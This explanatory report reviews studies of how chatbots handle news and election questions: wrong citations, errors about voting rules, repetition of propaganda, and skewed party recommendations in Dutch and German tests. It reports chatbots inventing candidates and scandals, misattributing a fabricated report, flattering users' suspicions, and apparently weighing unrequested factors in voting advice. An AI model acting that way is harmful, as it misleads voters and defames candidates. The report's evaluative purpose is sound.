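Chatbots often credit the wrong person or publisher. According to Forum AI, Claude attributed two remarks about Democrats' use of social media to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, when NPR had quoted Adelita Grijalva. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 articles by 20 publishers and asked each tool to identify the article and its source. Over 60 percent of the 1,600 answers were wrong. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's search tool was completely right about 28 percent of the articles and completely wrong about 57 percent, while Perplexity, the best of the eight, was wrong about 37 percent. The tools tested are now nearly two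 years old. Some of the confusion arises because many sites carry copies of the same article, and the EBU and BBC list credit to a syndicated copy among the common faults.

An answer can also be right even when the pages it links to don't support it. The New York Times asked the AI company Oumi to check for this in AI Overviews, Google's AI search summaries. Oumi ran questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult trivia questions, through Google Search (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). One AI judge checked whether each summary contained the right answer, and another checked every statement in it against the passages Google had linked. Of 1,609 summaries, 91 percent gave the right answer, but only 39 percent gave the right answer and had every statement supported by the linked passages. The passages did not support a third of the individual statements.

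Google's summaries seem to have become more accurate but harder to verify. Oumi compared the summaries for 158 questions before and after Google switched the underlying model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct summaries rose from 89 to 94 percent, which could be chance. The share that were correct but included an unsupported statement rose from 37 to 56 percent, which is hard to explain by chance.

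The study has two limits. SimpleQA contains no questions about current news, and Google objected that its questions don't reflect what people search for. Oumi's judge checked claims against only the passage Google linked, and the rest of the page might have contained the missing support. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis found that about one claim in nine was unsupported by the sources cited, a much lower rate. Most of those claims had no citation, and only a small fraction were invented.

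Out-of-date facts cause few of the errors that chatbots make when they search the web. Suzgun and colleagues sorted nearly 1,500 errors by cause and attributed only 1.8 percent to old information or confused dates. In 71.5 percent of cases, the model had found no useful page or had found a page other than the one that contained the detail. Once a model had the right page, it rarely misread it. Chatbots can still get numbers wrong in ways that readers would miss, such as giving a market date that is one day off. Forum AI found that Gemini had put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums for 2026 at 65 to 67 percent, when the approved average was about 22 percent.

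Opinion presented as fact is harder to count because graders have to decide whether a statement is fact or opinion, though some cases are clear. When asked about political corruption, ChatGPT declined to call anyone legally corrupt without a conviction, then gave a shortlist with Donald Trump as "the clearest top case". Grok attributed most of the shortage of women in technology to differences in interests and "cognitive profiles" between the sexes, and stated this contested explanation as settled.

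### Topics with few reliable pages

Suppose a propaganda network invents a quotation and posts it on fifty websites. No newspaper has heard of the quotation, so a chatbot's web search returns only those fifty sites and nothing that contradicts it. Researchers call this lack of reliable coverage a data void. It lasts until a newspaper or fact-checker publishes something about the claim, which may take days.

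NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and tracks false claims, regularly tests whether chatbots repeat those claims. For each of ten false claims spreading online, it gives every chatbot a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request to write something promoting it. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier.

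The doubling is partly due to fewer refusals. The chatbots declined to answer 31 percent of the prompts in 2024 and none in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (2025). They therefore resisted the false claim in about 51 percent of cases in 2024 and 65 percent in 2025. Among the prompts they did answer, the share that repeated the claim rose from about 26 to 35 percent, much less than a doubling. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) cites web access as another cause, since it lets chatbots find propaganda as well as reporting.

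The rate had fallen to just over 28 percent by January 2026, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). But NewsGuard uses new claims each time and had added an eleventh chatbot, so the fall may not mean that chatbots got better. Scores for single chatbots are even less certain. In August 2025, Claude repeated false claims in response to three of 30 prompts (10 percent) and Gemini in response to five (nearly 17 percent). NewsGuard tests only false claims already in circulation, so its figures don't measure how often chatbots get ordinary news wrong.

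Comparing answers in different languages is a cleaner test of the data-void explanation. Lin and Blachez (2026), writing for NewsGuard, tested 11 chatbots on the same ten false pro-China claims in English and Mandarin. The chatbots repeated the claims 24 percent of the time in English and 33 percent in Mandarin. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the Chinese state's heavy influence on what websites publish in Mandarin, which is the most likely reason because the claims were identical. State media may also have shaped the models during training, which would have the same effect.

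Thin news coverage can harm voters even when they encounter no propaganda. In the Stanford-led test, every model did worst in Hindi, scoring an average of 79 percent, compared with 89 to 91 percent in the other languages. The models wrote fluent Hindi, but their searches often missed the local article and returned an English page on a similar subject. English Wikipedia was the most cited website for questions in Hindi. Local races in American elections may have the same problem, since a county's only newspaper may have closed.

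Publishers can widen the gap when they block AI companies from reading their sites, as the BBC does. This may matter little for big stories. In the Stanford-led test, Claude and GPT-5 almost never cited the BBC but still answered at least 85 percent of the questions correctly from other sources. But when only one local paper has covered a story, chatbots have no other source to use.

Chatbots sometimes cite state media even when a data void can't be the reason. Claude cited the Chinese state tabloid Global Times when asked what form of government the United States has, a subject that many better sources cover. Forum AI found that 35 percent of answers on foreign policy cited at least one state-controlled outlet. The share was 51 percent for ChatGPT and 44 percent for Grok. These figures depend on how Forum AI counts. It treats Al Jazeera as state-controlled but not the BBC or NPR, and an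 answer that cites a Russian outlet to report what Russia claims would also count.

### Chatbots compared with search, newspapers and friends

Most of these tests compare chatbots' answers with an ideal answer, so a 45 percent rate of significant problems doesn't show whether a voter would do better to use another source. The best comparison with other sources so far is NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), for which NPR and NewsGuard put the same 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026. The questions covered 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

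The chatbots debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They left the stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though NPR graded the search engines leniently. A page of links passed if any relevant result avoided repeating the false story, whether or not a reader would have clicked on it. AI summaries did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked the stories most of the time, but Bing's usually did not. A Google spokesperson objected that such queries are rare and that many "failed" answers still gave useful context.

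The researchers did not count an answer as a success just because it included a caveat. Meta AI repeated an invented report about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and credited it to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. Only in the sixth paragraph did Meta AI mention that it could find no official confirmation. NPR also found that state-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones, though this may be because few other outlets had covered those stories.

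The Tow Center's test shows that the AI tools failed at something search could do, but it doesn't show which of the two is better in general. The researchers chose excerpts that led to the original article within the first three results on Google, which guaranteed that Google would succeed.

Newspaper stories contain errors too. In a survey that the journalism researcher Scott Maier published in 2005, people cited in local stories in 14 American newspapers found errors in 61 percent of the stories. Like Forum AI's measure, this one counts a whole text as faulty if it contains a single mistake. The figure can't be compared directly with Forum AI's 30 percent, because people who appear in a story can catch errors that an outside grader would miss. But it does suggest that a long text without any errors is a high standard for anyone.

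There is even less evidence about the news people get from friends and family. Carlson's experiment showed that people learn less from an acquaintance's account of an article than from the article itself, but nobody has graded what voters' friends say about current news by the rules that the EBU or Forum AI applied to chatbots.

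## Tests of chatbot answers about how to vote and who is standing

Questions about voting should be easier to grade than questions about the news, because election offices publish the correct answers to most of them. Test results still vary widely, from no false statements in one test to half the answers judged inaccurate in another. Chatbots have improved since the oldest of these tests, in early 2024, but even tests from the same few months of 2026 disagree.

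### Half wrong in early 2024

In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects, run by Proof News and a laboratory at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, invited more than 40 election officials and AI experts to ask the kinds of questions voters ask. Proof News built software that sent each of their 26 questions to five models at once: GPT-4, Claude, Gemini, Meta's Llama 2 and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral. The experts then voted in teams on whether each of the 130 answers was accurate, complete, harmful or biased.

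Most of the experts rating an answer judged it inaccurate in 51 percent of cases and harmful in 40 percent, for example because it might discourage someone from voting. None of the five models correctly explained how to register in Nevada. Four of them gave a deadline weeks before the election, although the state began allowing same-day registration in 2019. When the experts asked where to vote in a zip code in a mostly Black part of North Philadelphia, Gemini answered that the zip code had no voting precinct. Llama 2 said Californians could vote by text message, which no state allows.

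GPT-4 did much better than the other models, with about one inaccurate answer in five, while Gemini, Llama 2 and Mixtral each got more than 60 percent wrong. GPT-4 did well on polling places because it linked to official resources instead of naming locations. Gemini produced long lists of addresses, many of them outside the zip code in question. Across the test, inaccurate answers were longer on average than accurate ones.

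These figures are mainly of historical interest because the companies have since replaced all the models, which probably answered from their training data without searching the web.

### Accurate answers that leave things out

States United tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers twice. In September and October 2025, its researchers collected 497 responses to questions about how to register and the dates of the primary and general elections in six states. Google's AI made factual errors in 6.9 percent of its answers and ChatGPT in 8.2 percent. In January and February 2026, the researchers collected 402 responses about three of the six states, using a longer list of questions that covered voting by mail, polling places and candidates, and found no factual errors.

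The improvement is probably real, since the second round added harder questions, but finding zero errors in that round is somewhat weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears. The researchers had dropped Nevada, Wisconsin and North Carolina, and North Carolina was later one of the three worst states in ISD's test. Google also switched to plain links during this round, and a list of links contains no statement that could be false. At least 79 of the 402 responses were such lists. Even if the other 323 were all written answers, finding no errors among them would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 1 percent.

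The remaining problems were omissions. ChatGPT mentioned the state's election website in only 39.4 percent of its answers, and Google did so in 55.6 percent of the summaries it wrote before the switch. States United calls this the most important measure of an answer's usefulness. That is debatable for a question like the date of the general election, where the voter needs only the correct date. It makes more sense for registration, because a voter who has read a correct explanation still has to find the form.

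In States United's tests, ChatGPT omitted at least one declared candidate from 88.9 percent of its lists for governors' races. That figure appears to represent 16 of 18 lists, judging by the percentages given by platform and by state, so two or three different answers would have changed it considerably. In the breakdown by state, every list for Arizona's crowded race was incomplete, compared with 78 percent for Michigan and 44 percent for Pennsylvania. About a third of ChatGPT's lists for attorney general and secretary of state were incomplete.

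States United regards this weakness as structural, because candidates keep filing while AI systems retrieve information only periodically. That seems too pessimistic, since a chatbot with web search looks up pages when someone asks, and states publish their official filings. ChatGPT relied on Wikipedia instead. Its answers about candidates averaged five to seven Wikipedia links and almost never linked directly to a state election site. OpenAI could change which pages its system prioritizes without waiting for a better model.

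### Ten states in English and Spanish

ISD's test covered the rules in much more detail. De la Fuente and colleagues wrote 15 ordinary questions and five loaded ones for each of ten states, and put them to six models in English and Spanish, collecting 2,400 answers. Seven of the ordinary questions were the same in every state, and eight were about the state's own rules. Before grading, the researchers used official sources to write a full reference answer to each ordinary question. An AI model then flagged possible faults in the chatbots' answers, and seven analysts assigned the grades.

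In English, 71 percent of the answers to ordinary questions were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 89 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, while Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark scored between 61 and 66 percent. With 150 English answers per model, chance could easily produce the gap between the top two or the order of the bottom four, but it is unlikely to produce the gap between the two groups.

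GPT-5.5 and Gemini scored similarly but cited very different sources. Government sites made up 95 percent of GPT-5.5's 867 citations but 38 percent of Gemini's 2,648, and Gemini relied more on commercial and civic sites such as Ballotpedia. A long list of official links is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is right.

Many errors came from recent changes in the law. Since 2024 Minnesota has let any adult US citizen witness an absentee ballot, but the models often gave the old rule, which required the witness to be a notary or a registered Minnesota voter. In Pennsylvania, a court ruled in 2025 that officials cannot reject a mail ballot only because the date on its envelope is wrong or missing. All six models missed this ruling in at least one language.

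A Pennsylvanian who takes unnecessary care over the date loses nothing, but a Minnesotan who knows no registered voter in the state might give up on voting by mail. Several other answers suggested that anyone may return another person's ballot, which can be a crime in some states.

The four questions that the models got wrong most often, out of 150, account for more than a tenth of all the wrong or outdated answers in the test. Two were the Minnesota and Pennsylvania questions. A third was about Arizona's deadline for fixing a mismatched signature, and the fourth asked whether an Ohioan who had missed the deadline for changing address could still vote. Ohio's rules depend on the case, but the models gave instructions without qualification, often naming the wrong polling place.

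The share of answers that were accurate and complete fell from 71 percent in English to 55 percent in Spanish. GPT-5.5 dropped only 7 points, while DeepSeek, Gemini and Muse Spark each dropped more than 20. About two-thirds of the overall drop came from answers that were accurate but incomplete. When asked whether a person can vote by mail in a given state, the models gave accurate and complete answers 77 percent of the time in English and 42 percent of the time in Spanish. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so the omissions were not simply the result of shorter answers. Literal translation caused part of the problem, for example by blurring the difference between a polling place and a county election office.

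### One set of answers, three error rates

The 900 English answers to ISD's ordinary questions support three different error rates, depending on what counts as an error.

| What counts as an error | Share of answers | Out of 900 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that contradicts the official rules | 6% | about 54 |
| The same, plus rules and dates that used to be right | 12% | about 108 |
| The same, plus correct answers with something important missing | 29% | about 261 |

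The incomplete answers make up 16 percent, and rounding explains why 12 and 16 do not add up to 29.

ISD treats 12 percent as the share of answers that could seriously mislead a voter, but by its own grading rules that is probably too low. The rules define an incomplete answer as one that is correct at its core but could still lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a voter being turned away at the polling station. The analysts also gave this grade to some answers that lacked only a useful detail. The share of answers that could cause someone to lose their vote is therefore somewhere between 12 and 29 percent, and the grades are not precise enough to narrow that range.

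The choice of definition also affects comparisons between languages and states. If only wrong and outdated answers count, the rate was 18 percent for Spanish speakers and 12 percent for English speakers, a gap of 6 points. If omissions count as well, the gap was 16 points. Pennsylvania had the highest share of accurate and complete answers of the ten states, but 16 percent of its answers were wrong or outdated, compared with 7 percent in Georgia, so either state could rank first depending on the measure.

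States United counted an answer as inaccurate if any checkable claim in it was incorrect, so an outdated deadline would make an answer inaccurate. Its 0 percent is therefore best compared with ISD's 12 percent.

### Invented scandals and missing districts

The think tank Demos ran the main British test before the Scottish Parliament election of May 2026. On 27 March, it put 75 questions about three real constituencies to each of five services: ChatGPT, Gemini, Google's AI Overviews, Grok and Replika. Robinson and Chambers report in *A Scottish Post* (2026) that about 34 percent of the answers contained factual errors, with 25.3 percent partly accurate and 8.75 percent entirely wrong. Another 55.6 percent were entirely accurate, and the remaining tenth presumably contained nothing to grade.

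The trade publication Local Government Lawyer lists some of the errors. One service got the election date wrong, and another error was about whether voters had to bring identification. That rule is easy to get wrong in Scotland, where people voting in person need photo identification for a UK general election but not for a Scottish Parliament election. The services also made up a candidate, an expenses scandal and a nepotism scandal.

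An error rate doesn't reflect the particular harm done by invented scandals. A voter can check a deadline on an official page, but no official page confirms that a candidate did not falsify expense claims. The candidate, like Curt Meier in Wyoming, will probably never see the chatbot's answer.

The 34 percent average covers five services, and Demos found large differences in reliability between them. One of them, Replika, is a companion chatbot that people mostly talk to as a friend. Few voters would think to ask it about their constituency, but those who did would have no reason to expect it to be less reliable on the subject than ChatGPT.

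The Washington Post's test, which Schaul and Duncan published on 24 October 2026, asked for more in a single request, a complete voter guide for an address. To produce one, the chatbot must find the district, the races and the candidates, and an early mistake makes later parts of the guide wrong. Wilkins (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* that the Post examined 3,000 guides. In one of them, ChatGPT gave a Missouri voter a Senate race that was not taking place.

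Suppose that 100 voters each ask for a guide and the Post's rates hold, with no congressional district in 48 percent of answers and the wrong one in 22 percent of the rest:

- 48 get no district.
- 52 get a district, and for 11 of them it is the wrong one (52 × 0.22 ≈ 11).
- 41 get the right district (52 × 0.78 ≈ 41).

Fewer than half of the voters learn their district, but only 11 get a wrong answer. The error rate depends on what counts as an error. Wilkins's article reports "A nearly 48-percent error rate", which includes every missing district but none of the wrong ones. Counting both gives 59 percent, and counting only the wrong answers gives 11 percent. Wrong answers are more dangerous, because a voter who gets no district can see that something is missing.

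The journalists tested one address per county, so a county with a few hundred residents counted as much as Los Angeles County. Weighting by population might make the results worse, because large counties are more often split between districts, although there are also more pages about big cities for chatbots to use. The chatbots would probably have done better if the journalists had asked only for the district, just as the models ISD tested did better when asked directly about Utah's signature rule.

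### False claims of election fraud

Chatbots have done best on loaded questions, which contain false or misleading claims. ISD asked five for each state, on topics such as noncitizens voting, tampering with voter rolls and fraud with mail ballots. The models refuted the claim in 91 percent of their English answers and 89 percent of their Spanish ones. They agreed with it in only 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones.

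Most of the other answers took no clear position. In English, this was true of 22 percent of Muse Spark's answers and 18 percent of Gemini's, but no more than 4 percent of any other model's. GPT-5.5 and Grok directed people to reliable sources more than 90 percent of the time, compared with about 40 percent for Muse Spark. A fifth of Muse Spark's citations on these questions were to social media, nearly all of them to Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns.

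An AI model graded these answers, and analysts who checked a 5 percent sample judged it at least 92 percent accurate. But even a correct grade can mislead if it treats every failure to refute a claim as a fault. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting, the collecting of other people's ballots, in North Carolina. In 2019, however, the state's board of elections threw out the result of a congressional race after an operative working for the Republican candidate had run an illegal scheme to collect absentee ballots. A hedged answer may have been the accurate one, depending on how far the question went beyond that case.

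The models handled specific allegations from past elections better than general worries about voting machines, ballot harvesting or noncitizens. De la Fuente and colleagues think this is because journalists and fact-checkers have written at length about the past allegations, which gives a model something to cite. Vague worries are also harder for both reporters and chatbots to debunk.

ISD asked each question only once and warned that models might give way in a longer conversation. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, tested this in a study published in August 2026. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study, described it in an interview, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026). The researchers posed as people who sympathised with election conspiracy theories, used questions that X users had asked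 Grok about claims they had heard, and kept pushing when a chatbot disagreed. Every chatbot disputed every theory, which surprised Norden, who knew of studies in which chatbots tended to end up agreeing with the user.

The chatbots' answers were less reliable in the details. Half contained a factual error or a bad citation. A third had a factual error and a third had a broken link or misleading citation, so about a sixth had both. Norden said that many of the broken links led to government pages, including some from the Justice Department, that the Trump administration had taken down. Those links had once worked, so they are not evidence that the chatbots invented sources. But someone who already suspects a cover-up may not be reassured by a missing government page, and a wrong date or figure would give them an excuse to dismiss the rest of the answer.

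Norden says the chatbots often praised the user's patriotism or sympathised with their suspicion before presenting the evidence. He considers this flattery useful because research suggests that people accept corrections more readily from someone who takes their concerns seriously. ISD looked for a similar behaviour, which it called validating the user's values, and found that no model did it consistently. The Brennan Center's researchers had presented themselves as believers, which probably gave the chatbots more to sympathise with than a single loaded question did.

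In a May 2026 Rainey Center poll reported by Anchor Change, 43 percent of voters who had used or might use AI for political information said they would use it to check claims.

Chatbots have become firmer about claims of election fraud since 2024. In that year's Proof News test, Claude answered a question about voter fraud in Georgia by saying that reasonable people could disagree, and the experts called the answer extremely harmful. But all five models satisfied every rater on only one question, which came from a voter who thought the 2020 election had been stolen and wanted evidence to show others. Proof News suspected that the companies had installed special safeguards for that topic.

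The results from ISD and the Brennan Center look much better than NewsGuard's, probably because NewsGuard picks claims that are still spreading, while the election tests used stories that journalists have been debunking for years. Norden expects the next false claims to repeat old themes, such as ballots that turn up after the polls close, and he is probably right. But if a video from one county appears on election night, a chatbot can only point out that earlier videos of this kind proved misleading, until a reporter or an official finds out what the new one shows.

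### Why the tests disagree

| Test | When | Questions | Answers with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof News | Jan 2024 | 26 voter questions, five models | 51% |
| States United | Sep–Oct 2025 | Registration and election dates, six states | 6.9% (Google), 8.2% (ChatGPT) |
| States United | Jan–Feb 2026 | Voting and candidates, three states | 0% |
| Demos, in Robinson and Chambers | Mar 2026 | Three Scottish constituencies, five services | 34% |
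| de la Fuente and colleagues | Jun 2026 | Ordinary voting questions in English, ten states | 12%, or 29% with omissions |
| Brennan Center, in Hendrix | Published Aug 2026 | Election conspiracy theories | about 33% |
| Washington Post | Published Oct 2026 | Voter guides for addresses | 11% wrong district, 59% no right district |

The kind of question probably explains more of the spread in error rates than anything else, and a tester can produce almost any rate by choosing the mix. The date of a general election is easy to get right because it is the same across the country and appears on thousands of pages. A congressional district, as in Memphis, is harder because it depends on an address and a recent map. State rules, which make up just over half of ISD's ordinary questions, fall in between because a page with the right answer exists but older pages contradict it.

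The choice of states also affects the results. ISD picked its ten states partly because they had recent changes in the law, lawsuits or past controversies, and it warns against treating its results as a national average. The figures probably understate how well chatbots answer voters in states whose rules have not changed for ten years. In Ohio, only 52 percent of the answers were accurate and complete, which is below the ten-state average.

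The correct answer can change over time, even within one state. Early in 2026 Arizona moved its primary from 4 August to 21 July, so 4 August was correct at the start of the year but wrong by June, when Muse Spark gave that date to ISD's researchers. States United had stopped collecting answers in February.

Whether tests used the voters' apps or the developer interface probably explains only a little of the disagreement, since the average gap of 3.4 points that Wang and colleagues measured is too small to account for the difference between 12 percent and zero. ISD notes that its June results may not fully reflect the work that OpenAI and Anthropic were doing with Democracy Works, the nonprofit behind TurboVote. Yet in October the Post's journalists found serious mistakes in voter guides from both ChatGPT and Claude.

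ISD ran each question once per model and language, and a chatbot may answer the same question differently the next time. Random variation largely averages out across 900 answers, where the margin of error is about three points, but it can greatly affect results for the smallest groups. The lowest figures in the ISD report are 27 percent accurate and complete answers for one model in North Carolina and 30 percent for one in Ohio. Each is based on only 30 answers, of which eight were accurate and complete in North Carolina and nine in Ohio. A second run could easily have changed either figure by ten points.

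Results also depend on how answers are graded. Forum AI's 90 percent, for example, included slant and poor sources. Even when graders judge only accuracy, the rule for combining their votes can change the result. Proof News called an answer inaccurate when more than half of its raters did, which gave 51 percent. If one rater's objection had been enough, the figure would have been 63 percent.

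## Tests of chatbots asked which party or candidate to choose

There is no official answer to which party someone should vote for, so most researchers compare a chatbot's advice with the result of a voting advice application, which matches voters to parties by a fixed rule. In a Dutch test in 2025, chatbots kept recommending the same two parties, while in a German study in 2026, a newer chatbot usually agreed with the application. In both studies, when a chatbot chose a different party from the application, that party tended to be on the same side of politics.

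### How a voting advice application works

The best-known voting advice applications are StemWijzer and Kieskompas in the Netherlands and Wahl-O-Mat in Germany. The Dutch sites ask about 30 policy questions, according to *Fact check*, a Euronews article by Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025). Wahl-O-Mat users can agree with, disagree with or take a neutral position on statements that the parties have already responded to. The site then ranks the parties by how close they are to the user.

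Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, the German study, use a common form of the rule. For each issue, it takes the gap between the voter's position and the party's, multiplies the gap by the issue's importance to the voter, and adds up the results:

distance to party *j* = Σᵢ *wᵢ* · |*xᵢ* − *zᵢⱼ*|

Here *xᵢ* is the voter's position on issue *i*, *zᵢⱼ* is party *j*'s position on it, and *wᵢ* is the issue's importance. The party with the smallest distance is the best match. Atkinson and Saproza put a minus sign in front of the sum and call the result "congruence", so a perfect match scores zero and anything less scores below zero.

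The table applies the rule to an invented voter and two invented parties. It uses the German study's scales, which run from 1 to 11 for positions and from 1 to 5 for importance.

| Issue | Voter | Importance | Party A | Weighted gap to A | Party B | Weighted gap to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes and services (11 = more services, higher taxes) | 8 | 3 | 5 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 9 | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| Immigration (11 = restrict it) | 7 | 2 | 7 | 0 × 2 = 0 | 2 | 5 × 2 = 10 |
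| Climate (11 = put growth first) | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 × 5 = 15 | 3 | 0 × 5 = 0 |
| Total distance | | | | 24 | | 13 |

The rule recommends Party B. Without the weights, the two parties would tie, each with gaps adding up to 6. If the voter swapped the weights she gives to immigration and climate, Party A would win, 15 to 28, even though her opinions had not changed.

The designers of a voting advice application choose its issues, scales and weights, and research that Atkinson and Saproza cite confirms that the choice of matching rule affects the recommendations. The application is therefore not neutral, but anyone who doubts its result can look up the party positions and redo the calculation.

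### The Dutch test

On 21 October 2025, eight days before a general election, the Dutch Data Protection Authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. The authority, which also coordinates the country's supervision of algorithms, had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for advice. Firstpost's *Don’t let AI chatbots tell you how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* reports that the profiles came from established voting aids.

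Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025) reports that in over 56 percent of cases, the top recommendation was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's far-right Party for Freedom, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of Greens and Labour. For one of the four chatbots, the figure was over 80 percent. Four other parties (BBB, CDA, SGP and DENK) almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched their views.

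The popularity of the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA does not justify how often the chatbots recommended them. Both parties were leading in the forecasts, but the authority had written the same number of profiles for every party, and 15 parties held seats at the time, according to Reuters' *Dutch watchdog warns voters against using AI chatbots ahead of election* (2025). If the chatbots had matched each profile to its party, these two would have come first in 2 cases out of 15, or about 13 percent. At least 43 percent of the recommendations must therefore have gone to the wrong party, counting only the mistakes that favoured these two.

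Reports differ on the size of the test. Two hundred profiles for each of 15 parties would make 3,000, but Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 and adds that the chatbots had to name the three best matches for each profile. The 13 percent figure is the same for either total, as long as the authority divided the profiles equally among the parties.

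Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Euronews that language models predict likely words, so they tend to pick a party that fits a voter's end of the spectrum and "seems like a safe choice". He said one party on the left and one on the right took nearly all the votes at their end, and the centre was under-represented. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't fit JA21, a small right-wing party that the chatbots recommended surprisingly often, although it is fairly new and gets much less press coverage than the PVV. The amount of text about a party therefore can't be the only factor.

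The favoured parties also vary from test to test. In July 2025, *AI knows who you should vote for* (Vels, 2025) described an earlier test in which Grok mostly named the VVD, a centre-right party, and ChatGPT named D66, a centrist one. Gemini's advice changed, and Copilot declined to give any. Researchers at the University of Copenhagen found in 2026 that ChatGPT, Gemini and other popular chatbots favoured certain Danish parties too (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026). Several chatbots seem to concentrate on a few parties, though which parties may differ between chatbots.

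D66, which rarely came first in the authority's test, went on to become the largest party. This doesn't make the advice wrong, since good advice depends on a voter's views. But many voters were still open to advice in the last days. NKO's *Veelstemming*, a report on the election from a long-running Dutch voter study, found that 40 percent of voters chose their party only a few days before the election or on the day itself, and that D66 did well among them. In a survey discussed before the election by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, 17 percent of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 6 percent of those aged 55 and over.

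### Gemini and 6,022 German voters

Atkinson and Saproza tested Gemini 3 Flash with real voters' survey answers instead of written profiles. The answers came from the German Longitudinal Election Study, a national survey that asked respondents after the February 2025 federal election about their positions on taxes, immigration and climate, and how important each issue was to them. The researchers gave Gemini the answers of the 6,022 respondents who had voted, in files of 20 people at a time, and asked which party each person should vote for.

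They then compared each recommendation with the person's actual vote and with the party that the distance rule would choose. They called this rule the "Expert model" because the party positions came from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on policy scales.

Gemini picked the same party as the expert model for just under 70 percent of voters. Its recommendation was closer to voters' views than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases, was that same party in just over a third, and was further away in just over 12 percent. The average gain in congruence was 7.84 points, roughly what a voter would gain if the chosen party moved a point and a half closer on an issue of the highest importance.

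These gains are less impressive than they sound because people vote for many reasons that the three scales leave out, such as a party's leader, its record in government or its stance on the war in Ukraine. Someone who votes for Die Linke, the Left party, because they want rent control can look badly matched on taxes, immigration and climate without having made a mistake. Voters for Die Linke and the BSW, a newer party that combines left-wing economics with restrictive views on immigration, appeared to gain the most from Gemini's advice, probably in part because the scales miss much of what attracted them. Atkinson and Saproza accept this limit and treat the comparison with actual votes as only an initial test.

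The expert model is a stricter comparison because it always recommends the party closest to the voter, so by this measure nobody is worse off following it. Gemini had the same positions and importance ratings but failed to recommend the closest party for 32 percent of voters. Simply calculating the distances would have given better recommendations. The study therefore supports asking a chatbot over getting no advice, but not over using a voting advice application.

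Atkinson and Saproza write that Gemini saw only preferences and priorities, but they list the party each person had voted for among the columns they kept for the files. If Gemini could see that column, it may have favored that party. It can't have relied on the column heavily, since it named the same party for only about a third of voters.

Gemini's mistakes favoured the far-right AfD and disadvantaged Die Linke. It advised 29 percent of the sample to vote for the AfD, compared with 19 percent for the expert model and just under 15 percent who said they had voted for the party. Nearly all the extra AfD recommendations went to people to whom the expert model recommended the centre-right CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP. Gemini recommended Die Linke to less than 2 percent of the sample, compared with 5 percent for the expert model, and directed most of the people it steered away from the party to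 the centre-left SPD.

Atkinson and Saproza suggest that the AfD may appear more often in Gemini's training data because it is controversial, or that Gemini may rate the CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push voters who want less immigration toward the AfD. Gemini's recommendations may also have taken into account which parties could win seats. German parties normally need 5 percent of the vote to enter parliament, and for much of the campaign Die Linke and the BSW were polling around or below that level. It can be reasonable to warn someone about a wasted vote, but the researchers had asked for a recommendation based on preferences and priorities, and a voter would want to know if the answer depended on something else.

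The predicted gain from the advice was 43 percent larger for people with the lowest interest in politics than for those with the highest, and 32 percent larger for the least educated than for the most educated. The least interested and least educated gained more because their actual votes had been further from their views, not because Gemini was better at finding their closest party.

### Why the two tests disagree

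One possible explanation is that chatbots improved, since Gemini 3 Flash came out after the Dutch test. Nobody has tested this by giving the newer model the Dutch profiles or the older ones the German survey. Improvement is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the Copenhagen researchers still found chatbots favouring certain parties in spring 2026, and Gemini 3 Flash favoured the AfD.

The tests also required different amounts of knowledge. To match a voter on three issues with one of seven German parties, a chatbot needs to know 21 party positions, all on well-known subjects. If the Dutch profiles covered all 30 questions in a typical voting aid, a chatbot had to know 450 positions to match them with 15 parties, many on subjects where a small party has said very little. The German voters had also rated the importance of each issue, so Gemini did not have to guess their priorities.

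The choice of voters affects the scores even more. The German sample resembled the electorate, so a chatbot that ignored a small party lost few points. Gemini could agree with the expert model about most people while almost never recommending Die Linke, because that party was the best match for only 5 percent of them. The Dutch test counted every party equally, so a chatbot that never named BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK would fail on 27 percent of the profiles (4 of every 15), though these parties together held only 12 percent of the seats in parliament (18 of 150).

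Both kinds of sample are valid, because a representative sample shows how often chatbots would give a typical voter poor advice, and a sample with equal numbers for each party shows whether chatbots treat parties fairly. The second measure matters to small parties because a chatbot that is right for 88 percent of voters could still be wrong for every supporter of a small party.

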